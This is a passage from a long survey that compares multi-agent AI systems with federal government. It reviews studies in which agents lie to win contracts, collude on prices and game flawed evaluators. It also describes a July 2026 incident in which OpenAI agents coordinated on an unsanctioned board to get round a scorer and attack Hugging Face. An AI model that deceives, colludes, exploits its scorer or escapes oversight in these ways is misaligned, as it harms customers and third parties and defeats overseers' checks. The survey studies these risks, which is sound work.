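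Other results support the general pattern. On software repair and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Results from three newer models on web research also fit the threshold. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and its best team improved on that by only 7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 36% and 34% of the time alone, and their best teams improved on that by about 40%. But the fitted model predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, and it was wrong each time.

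### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures use traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause relative to a single agent. They don't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. If three isolated workers all search the wrong filing, the trace contains a lot of wasted work, but the team fails at most one task, and it may succeed if one of them later finds the right filing.

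The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. A single agent fails about 53% of the tasks here, so even a team that failed every task would score only 1.9, far below 17. Kim and colleagues put the task-level measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent workers and 1.01 for centralized teams.

An orchestrator's checks therefore seem to catch enough mistakes to make a team roughly as reliable as a single agent. The trace figures are also a poor guide to any particular task, because the study uses one value per architecture for all six benchmarks. When the statistical model includes other features of a team, such as its efficiency, the trace-level factor by itself has no clear relation to success.

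### Historical governments as agent teams

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) tested a wider range of structures. They based seven team structures for AI agents on historical governments and ran them on three models. In the design based on China's Tang dynasty, for example, one agent drafts a plan, a second approves it or sends it back, and six "ministries" then carry it out in parallel. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 23 tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

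| Design | Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One worker | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One gate, then parallel ministries | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| "US Federal" | Chain with five gates | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
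| Edo Japan | Four parallel domains | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best design was different for each model. The Tang design came first on MiniMax and last on Gemini. The ranking also changed with the tasks. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the Soviet design rose from last to first on Kimi, and the gap between the best and worst designs shrank from about 60 percentage points to 8 to 12.

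The "US Federal" design is a chain of five gates, each of which can stop the work. It contains no states, so it tests checks and balances rather than federalism, and its low scores aren't evidence for or against leaving decisions to units. If each gate passes good work 90% of the time, only 59% of good work gets through all five. Bednar warned about this drawback of extra safeguards. On MiniMax, the design scored zero on 12 of the 23 tasks because a gate had ended the work.

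The Edo design is closer to a federation. An orchestrator gives work to four domains, which carry it out in parallel without consulting one another. The design ranked first with Gemini, second with MiniMax and next to last with Kimi. On the longer tasks, it did about as well as a single agent or slightly worse. Its domains don't compete, because the team succeeds only if every required domain does its part.

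The designs also differed in the written instructions and personas they gave the agents, which could account for part of the gaps. Budgets differed too, unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues. On MiniMax, the single agent used about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, while the Tang team used 92,000. Some of the Tang design's advantage may come from using about ten times as many tokens. Extra tokens can't explain the Edo design's lead on Gemini, where it used slightly fewer than the single agent.

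### Gates that never approve

On Kimi, the Tang gate often rejected drafts repeatedly, up to 15 times in a row, which Fei and colleagues call a gate loop. Of the 23 tasks, 18 reached the 32-step limit without approval. Tasks took 26.7 steps on average, compared with 5.9 on MiniMax, where the same gate worked well.

The same gate can be harmless with one model and ruinous with another because models differ in how often their drafts pass. If the gate approves each draft with probability a, the team needs 1/a drafts on average, which is two if a is 50% and twenty if a is 5%. If the model cannot produce what the gate requires, a is zero, and the loop ends only when the budget runs out.

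Fei and colleagues' software includes an optional guard that forces approval after a set number of rejections. This stops the loop, but it also lets through the work the gate rejected most often. A third option is to refer the dispute to a person or another agent that can overrule the gate. Whichever remedy a designer chooses, the gate should also explain what it requires, just as a federation should explain a common rule to a state that has misread it.

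### Between central control and full delegation

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, looked for a design between a centralized team and a decentralized one. In their centralized team, a controller plans the work, chooses workers and reviews their results. In the decentralized team, whichever agent holds a task can do it, split it or pass it on. Both teams used the same five agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B.

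A setting of 0 sends the whole task to the centralized system, and 1 sends it to the decentralized one. At settings in between, a coordinator splits the task into pieces and assigns each at random to one of the two systems. From 0 to 0.5, the pieces are small and the decentralized system's share rises from none to all. Just above 0.5, the pieces become larger and the share drops to almost none, then rises again. Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings in six cases, with two or three runs of each.

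| Test | Fully centralized | Fully decentralized | Best intermediate setting | Share of pieces meant for the decentralized system at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | Almost all |
| AIME (mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50% or almost none (tied) |
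| R-Bench-T (reasoning) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Almost none |
| SMFR (two-investor problems) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Almost none |

An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases. This is weak evidence for a mixed design, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, chance alone would put an intermediate setting first in 5.2 of the six cases on average, and in five or more cases about 81% of the time.

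Some of the differences in the table are not due to luck. On R-Bench-T and SMFR, all 13 intermediate settings did better than both endpoints. But the intermediate settings also split the task first, which the endpoints do not. At a setting of 0, the whole task goes to the centralized system. At 0.0001, the task is split but practically every piece still goes to that system, yet accuracy on BBH rises from 21.7% to 75.0%. Because this setting barely mixes the two systems, the gain must come from splitting the task or from how the coordinator combines the answers.

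Peng and colleagues caution that mixing may not have caused the gains. Only the AIME result and one of the two tied MMLU-Pro results come from settings that mix the systems substantially. The study gives better evidence about the size of the pieces. Larger pieces left agents more room to choose how to do the work, and the variance between runs was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high.

### Competition for tasks

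None of these teams runs a tournament in which workers attempt the same problem and an orchestrator picks the best answer. Suppose three workers each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. At least one succeeds 87.5% of the time, so an orchestrator that can recognize a correct answer gets most of the benefit of the extra attempts, while one that picks at random still succeeds only 50% of the time. The independent workers in the study by Kim and colleagues could not provide this benefit because the aggregator joined their outputs without choosing among them.

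*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) makes agents compete for work by auctioning individual reasoning steps to different models and tools. Before using the bidders' confidence, the system adjusts it to reflect how well they actually perform. On five main benchmarks, the system matched or beat a single model and two common ways of choosing among several models.

That adjustment matters because an overconfident agent can outbid a better one. Suppose a job is worth $10 if done correctly and costs either agent $2 to attempt. Agent A correctly estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time, so it expects the job to be worth $6 after costs. Agent B succeeds only 50% of the time but estimates 90%, so it expects $7 and wins the auction. The job's true expected value after costs falls from $6 to $3. *MarketBench* (2026) treats accurate estimates of success and cost as a requirement for taking part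 in a market. An agent can do the same damage by mistake that division managers in the model by Alonso and colleagues do by exaggerating on purpose.

A market of AI agents may need some competition to work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents bid for successive stages of a job. Even with imperfect competition, the agents stayed profitable and the work continued, but without competition the market collapsed. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes an earlier simulated market in which competing agents improved their products by imitating one another and trying to stand out, though the market tended toward one dominant winner.

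### Effects on honesty

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of competitive pressure, comparing the same debate with and without it. It used four agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In one version, the agents were told that only one could win and that the platform would remove the loser. A further version added a judge that commented on each proposal using criteria such as correctness and clarity.

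| Task | Measure (0 to 1) | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual web search | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Under pressure, agents boasted more and attacked one another more, especially on the open-ended tasks. Their factual accuracy also fell. The judge undid some of the damage on the open-ended tasks but halved accuracy on factual search, perhaps because its comments discouraged agents from trying unlikely answers. A biased judge, which favored particular agents whatever they proposed, encouraged flattery. Chinese officials who depend on their superiors' approval are similarly tempted to flatter them.

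In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client saw only what the bidders said, while an auditor compared their statements with the profiles. The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Although nobody had told the bidders they could deceive, they made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions.

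The agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their instructions once. Their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, but the share of turns containing a falsehood also rose for every model. Guidance toward honesty had mixed results. With it, Gemini won every contract, with falsehoods in only about 40% of its turns. But Gemini and Kimi each made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revising their instructions without it.

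This experiment has no version without a rival, so it can't show how much of the initial dishonesty came from competition. Lying is also unusually safe in it, because the client cannot check a claim or refuse to hire a bidder that deceived it before. As with standards for consumer products, competition is more likely to reward quality when the buyer can see it. The client and the auditor were both GPT-4o, an older model, and a more capable client might have been harder to fool.

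Agents can deceive without making false statements. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiate over who will take which of several tasks, and both sides usually pursue the same one. Of 135 agents that pursued the same task as the other side, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the other side using only true ones. An auditor that looked only for falsehoods would have missed most of the agents that misled. The paper also tested whether motive made the difference. Agents with a reason to avoid a task presented a movable 4 p.m. appointment as fixed, while agents without that reason treated it as movable. The maneuvering also interfered with the common goal, and only 16 of 70 negotiations produced a valid assignment of people to tasks.

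El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative changes, so a 188.6% increase would take a disinformation rate of 1% to about 2.9%. In the game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' announced intentions did not match their next action, and permission to lie raised the figure to 65%. Some of the mismatches may be changes of plan, so the increase after permission is better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44% itself.

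### Collusion between agents

Agents that are supposed to compete may learn not to. The usual test has two agents run rival firms and set prices over many rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the version designed by Fish and colleagues. The agents cannot send messages, but each sees past prices and sales and keeps notes for the next round. Economists call it tacit collusion if the agents keep prices high without any agreement. The threat of retaliation can help two sellers do this at their customers' expense, just as it can keep two states out of a race to the bottom.

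*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested how instructions affect a small model trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. In the table, a profit gain of 0% is what the two firms would earn under competition, and 100% is what they would earn as a monopoly.

| Instruction or benchmark | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive result | $1.47 | 0% |
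| Monopoly result | $1.93 | 100% |
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximize profit, with a warning that behavior is monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |

When told to avoid collusion, the agents earned less but charged customers more. A regulator that looked only at profits would have thought the instruction worked. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a similar instruction had the opposite effect on prices, lowering them to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the normal competitive level. Such an instruction therefore needs to be tested on the particular model that will receive it.

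*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that collusion weakened when the two agents differed, for example in model size or in how much they valued future profits. An orchestrator that takes bids from its workers might therefore get lower bids by using several different models. Replacing workers may help less. In a pilot described in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), new agents running GPT-6-Luna entered markets that had run for 30 rounds. They opened above the monopoly price, so the old collusion ended but competition did not return.

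Agents do not always collude. A second pilot in *Sticky Collusion* let five sellers chat with one another and pressured them to raise their margins. After 20 simulated hours, the trading price was clearly above the competitive price of $90 in only one of five sessions, where it was $97.13.

### How far the results carry to stronger models

The studies of team structure used models from 2025 and early 2026, which are well behind the best models at the end of 2026. Stronger models will pass the 45% threshold on many of these benchmark tasks, so splitting those tasks among several agents should help less. But people will give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. A designer therefore has to measure how well one agent does on the actual task before deciding whether to build a team.

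Gate loops may become rarer as models get better at meeting a gate's demands. However, general ability is an unreliable guide. Of the three models Fei and colleagues tested, Kimi had the lowest average score on the first benchmark and the highest on the second. Operators need to retest a team that works well with one model when they switch to another, even if the new model is better overall.

There is little sign that honesty or competition between agents improves automatically with newer models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, identical patient agents raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a newer closed-source model. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, among others, in a game where only one agent knows which room is deadly. Behavior varied between models from the same company. In 27% of its runs as the informed agent,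 GPT-5.6 Luna steered the others away from the room without explaining why. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs, and only full disclosure by the informed agent made a clear difference.

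## Agent markets and agent federations, as proposed and in operation

Experiments with a few agents on one task leave out much of what a federation must do, such as dividing money and settling disputes among members with different owners. Researchers have proposed markets and common rules for much larger populations of agents, but few organizations have built anything like them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for the Australian government and found that most had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent starts others to handle parts of a job in parallel.

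### Budgets, exit and common rules

Governments and agent teams face some of the same design problems, but with different tools:

| | Federation of governments | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Taxes, loans and grants | Computing time, tokens and calls to tools |
| Exit | People and firms choose where to go | An orchestrator or user sends the next task elsewhere |
| Judging results | Voters, investors and officials apply different standards | One evaluator often scores every worker |
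| Common rules | Constitution, courts and federal law | Message formats, permissions and limits in software |
| Mistakes | Differ between units, at least in part | May be identical if the workers are copies |
| Punishment | Lost elections, fines and lawsuits | Deletion or replacement |
| Voice | Votes, and sometimes a right to leave | None |

A hard budget constraint is easier to impose on an agent than on a province, because a team loses one task when an agent runs out of computing time, while a bankrupt province may have to close its hospitals. The constraint still requires a reliable measure of what the agent uses. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), an agent that searches for better algorithms may use a shared evaluator only a set number of times. It could evade the limit by scoring its ideas with a private script, so the researchers discard any run in which it does this.

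Agents that share a budget can overuse it. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 calls a day to an outside service, and each needs 80 to do its work. If each also tries to make 70 optional calls, they will attempt 1,500 in total and exhaust the budget early. Reid and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which even the agents that used little have to stop. Giving each agent a separate allowance of 100 calls would prevent this, but an agent with an unusually hard task could not use calls the others left over.

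Exit also works differently. An orchestrator can easily send its next task to another worker, so tasks are far more mobile than the households in Tiebout's model. But tasks have no preferences, so the orchestrator chooses for them. Routing therefore disciplines workers only as well as the orchestrator can judge them, which makes it closer to a tournament than to families choosing between towns.

### Copies, resets and the missing vote

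If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. Two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds nothing. Bednar's safeguards for federations had the same weakness when one party controlled all the safeguards. The problem is more common with agents because an operator can start hundreds of copies from one specification, and any flaw in it appears in every copy. Even agents from different companies may run on the same commercial model.

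Operators can also delete, reset or copy an agent at will, which undermines the repeated games that hold federations together. A state keeps its promises partly to protect future gains, and an agent that will stop running after today's task lacks that incentive. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents as they deter employees. An agent's owner can still lose money or reputation, so a penalty is more likely to work if it falls on the owner.

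The organizations that own agents are better suited than the agents themselves to the role that states play in a federation, because they can bargain over common rules and withdraw from an arrangement they dislike. Agents have no vote and no recognized right to leave. Giving each agent a vote would not turn a team of agents into a federation, since whoever could start the most copies would win.

### Virtual Agent Economies

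Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose markets in which agents trade on behalf of people and organizations. They call a linked set of these markets a "sandbox economy" and ask whether someone designed it and how easily events inside it can affect the ordinary economy, which they call its permeability. They expect that, without deliberate action, a highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

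Their concern is that agents trade faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe roughly $1 trillion off American share prices for a short time. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the businesses and households they serve. Tomašev and colleagues do not want a completely sealed market, which would be useless, so they suggest controlling what crosses the boundary. Their proposals fit together roughly as follows:

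1. Agents trade in a currency of their own. People oversee its exchange for ordinary money, which slows the spread of a crisis.
2. Each user receives the same starting amount of this currency.
3. Agents use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue.
4. When several agents contribute to a result, the system traces their contributions and passes part of the credit back to each.
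5. Digital credentials record who an agent is and what it has done. Other agents can check them before dealing with it.
6. Oversight agents watch for violations, and regulators can revoke credentials or expel agents that break the rules.

The auction follows an idea of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody prefers someone else's share. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. A fast computing slot is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, while access to a dataset is worth 30 to Ana and 60 to Ben. If each bids what the items are worth to them, Ana gets the slot and keeps 30 credits, and Ben gets the data and keeps 40. Each values their own share at 100 credits and the other's at 70, so neither wants to swap.

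Equal credits do not guarantee this outcome. If Ben's agent carelessly bids all 100 credits for the data, he ends up with data worth 60 to him and no credits. He would prefer Ana's slot and remaining credits, which are worth 70 to him. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of the same resources. They also note that an auction leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one to act for them.

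The starting allowance works as a hard budget constraint only if the issuer does not top it up whenever someone overspends. It also creates a reason to cheat, because one person could collect a thousand allowances by posing as a thousand users. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human. This requirement would restrict agents' freedom to multiply at will.

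The same currency could reward progress on a public goal, such as reducing pollution, which Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. They report criticisms of this approach in human economies, including that governments pick winners in advance and that progress on one goal can harm another. An agent might also find a way to earn the reward without making progress. Tomašev and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes without favoring particular organizations or methods, which would let participants compete over how to reach the goal.

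In this design, participants share a currency, an identity system and rules of trade, while users choose their goals and agents choose their bids. Tomašev and colleagues say that markets can coexist with central oversight, each working at a different scale. The design provides two of Weingast's five conditions, a common market and a budget limit, but Weingast also requires a limit on the center. Whoever issues the currency and revokes credentials could favor some users or exclude a competitor. A working version would need a way for participants to challenge such decisions.

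### Federated governance between organizations

Reid and colleagues propose a framework with three tiers, based on who deploys the agents and what rules interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations agree to common rules, but each keeps control of its own agents. In an open environment, agents may meet others that have accepted no common rules.

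The middle tier is the closest of the three to a federation. Its common part has two layers. The first is an agreement that binds the organizations, covering matters such as liability and how to settle disputes. The second is the infrastructure their agents share, including message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The framework divides the work between the common layers and the participants roughly as follows:

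| Matter | Common to all | Left to each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Meanings of key terms, message formats | What its agents try to achieve |
| Records | Identity system, log that reveals tampering | Signed records of its own agents' actions |
| Purchases | Confirmation of terms, cooling-off period | Spending limits, approval by its own staff |
| Shared resources | Quotas or prices, automatic pauses | How to use its allotment |
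| Private data | Map of what crosses between organizations, joint plan for leaks | Filters on what its agents send |
| Testing | Joint tests in a shared environment | Tests of its own agents |

One of their examples shows why both columns matter. A company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer cannot cancel the deal alone, and the seller may have begun to act on it. If the common rules had required a final confirmation, the buyer could have caught the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have given it a second chance to do so.

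Some rules have to apply to every participant because anyone who followed them alone would lose out. If agents learn to keep prices high together, their owners profit at customers' expense and have little reason to stop them. Similarly, a company that tells its agents to use a shared resource sparingly may leave more for its rivals. Spillovers like these can also start a race to the bottom between states. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the agreement require every participant to adopt some of the controls on its own agents, such as monitoring their messages for collusion. This requirement sets a minimum standard and shifts some authority to the center.

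Federated systems differ in who sets the rules. Participants may negotiate them, as members of a confederation would, or a marketplace may set terms that sellers can accept or reject. A seller's main protection is then the option to leave, which helps little if most of its customers shop in that marketplace.

A few systems already have parts of this structure. Reid and colleagues point to a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Agents from the software firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though the suppliers' negotiators are still human. Neither case tests the whole framework, which Reid and colleagues present as a set of options. Even at this stage, the major vendors could adopt different standards for identifying agents, so two companies that agree on every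 rule might still be unable to check each other's agents.

### How AlphaEvolve selects programs

The clearest competition now in operation is inside systems that one organization controls. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write many versions of a computer program and keeps the ones that score best. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), its reported uses include scheduling work in data centers and simplifying circuits in AI chips.

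Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used it to search for mathematical objects, such as efficient ways of packing shapes. One round goes like this:

1. The user has supplied a simple starting program, some advice and an evaluator, which is code that turns each result into a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model.
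3. The model writes altered versions. Each is a method of searching for the object, and may start from the best one found so far.
4. The evaluator runs every new program for the same fixed time, for instance 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the basis of the next round.

The division of authority is strict. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) explains that the evaluator stays fixed and only a marked block of code can change. Within that block, programs can differ as much as the language model can make them. Such a tournament could lose variety if every program descended from one early winner. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can keep groups of programs on separate "islands", a technique described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

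Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most, improved on several and fell short on others. On one fairly easy problem, running a cheap language model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost far less. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

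Some runs did better when they occasionally used a cheaper model instead of using only the best one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were different, even if weaker. This is a small practical argument for variety among units, although variety helps only because the evaluator can quickly discard the bad suggestions.

Callander and Harstad's model was meant to solve free-riding among states. Programs in this tournament cannot free-ride, because the system decides when each one runs and the center pays for all the trials. The center can also share every success immediately, and every later program can build on the results.

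### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Many scientific ideas have no score that a program can calculate in 100 seconds. Google's Co-Scientist therefore uses language models as judges. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a supervisor agent that hands out work and computing resources to specialized agents. After a scientist states a research goal, a hypothesis passes through these steps:

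1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes the hypothesis.
2. A reflection agent reviews it for errors and novelty.
3. A ranking agent compares it with another hypothesis, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner.
4. The result changes both hypotheses' Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the standard version, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time.
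5. An evolution agent combines or refines the leading hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament.
6. Another agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them on to the rest.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. This shows that the judge increasingly rated newer ideas above older ones, but not that the newer ideas were better. The proposing and judging agents all ran on Gemini 2.0 models, so they may have shared blind spots. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are not based on independent evidence of quality.

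Human experts gave weaker support. They ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Laboratory tests are better evidence because their results do not depend on a language model's opinion. Experts chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 highest-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Three of them inhibited leukemia cells. In a further test of three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, one inhibited the cells. That drug, KIRA6, worked on one type of leukemia cell at one-eighteenth of the dose needed to affect non-leukemia cells, but two of the other three types required a higher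 dose than the non-leukemia cells.

These tests show that the system can suggest useful candidates, but not that its tournament ranks good ideas above bad ones, because the laboratory tested only drugs that both the system and the experts favored. To check the ranking, researchers would also have to test some drugs from the bottom of the list.

### How a flawed evaluator misdirects every competitor

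Voters in each state of a federation judge separately, so a mistake in one state need not mislead the others. If a single evaluator judges every candidate, its mistakes affect the whole competition. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit such mistakes instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. If a curve must never fall below zero and the evaluator checks only 1,000 points along it, a program can win with a curve that dips below zero between them.

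Other users of AlphaEvolve have had similar trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data to the evaluator. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, an apparently perfect score could come from weak tests or a scoring defect.

More competition makes this worse. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw that gives it the top score. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% among 10 programs and more than 99% among 5,000. If one does, the next round starts from it, and its descendants inherit the trick. As in China's policy pilots, a larger trial does not correct a bias that affects every result.

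*ThetaEvolve* (2025) makes people responsible for designing an evaluator that programs cannot exploit. A second check after the competition can also help if it works differently from the first. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' cases, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another AI system proved that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could verify. For harder versions of the problem, the mathematicians checked the proofs by hand.

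### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The programs in AlphaEvolve exploit an evaluator's flaws by chance and selection, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's agents set out to study their evaluator during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examines events up to July 13. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

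The trouble began because some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon found out how to produce the expected answers, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent much of their later effort on getting around this check, which OpenAI had not included. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

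One agent became a center that nobody had designed. It took over from the founder of the message board and issued roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task or vetoing an action, although they sometimes came into conflict.

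Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. States tend to free-ride, and models of federalism usually assume that each unit looks after its own interests. This assumption may be a poor one for agents. Putting the group first could be useful in a team with a good common goal, but here it made the misconduct more effective, and the agents achieved things together that they probably could not have achieved alone.

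The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. About 7% of those records contained false entries created by agents, though the ones the investigators found were all small tests. OpenAI chose the dates, which left out earlier incidents in training. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions, which did not cover the company's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, still criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

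### Were the agents ever independent?

Separate workspaces did not make the agents independent, for at least three reasons. Most were copies of one model. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, roughly 5% of activity came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also faced similar tasks under the same scorer, so the same shortcut appealed to many of them. Finally, they could communicate through a shared service.

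Of 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They might have done so because they were copies, because they had a common problem or because others asked them to, and the evidence can't separate these causes. The figure is also weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents in the test as a whole, since the investigators studied only those that had used the board. Copies did not always behave alike, as at least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

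Even a modest link between agents greatly reduces what a large number of them can tell an observer. If any two results have a correlation of r, then n results carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. An operator who saw 1,200 agents agree might think the evidence overwhelming when it was closer to the agreement of ten.

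The incident also took place in what should be the easiest of Reid and colleagues' three tiers, since OpenAI controlled every agent. In a federated system, a company would have needed the others' cooperation to examine all the agents' records. Reid and colleagues recommend that testers act as an agent and try to break out of its limits. A tester working alone could miss a channel like this one, because no other agent would be using it. The test has to run many agents at once, and its designers should check every service the agents share, even those not meant to carry messages.

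## AI law in the United States, the European Union and China

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test and attacked a company that had no part in it, and state borders did not stop them. That month, Representative Erin Houchin cited a breakout of this kind as a reason for a national law, in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). American states have written most of the country's binding AI rules so far, and the federal government is debating how many of them to override. The European Union has one detailed AI law and shares its enforcement with 27 national governments. China's central government issues binding rules and lets selected cities try out others.

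### The American dispute up to December 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill would not have replaced those laws with federal ones. Senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and only the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it can preempt one. Trump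 could therefore use the order only to threaten lawsuits and withhold grants. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made a similar argument within days. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

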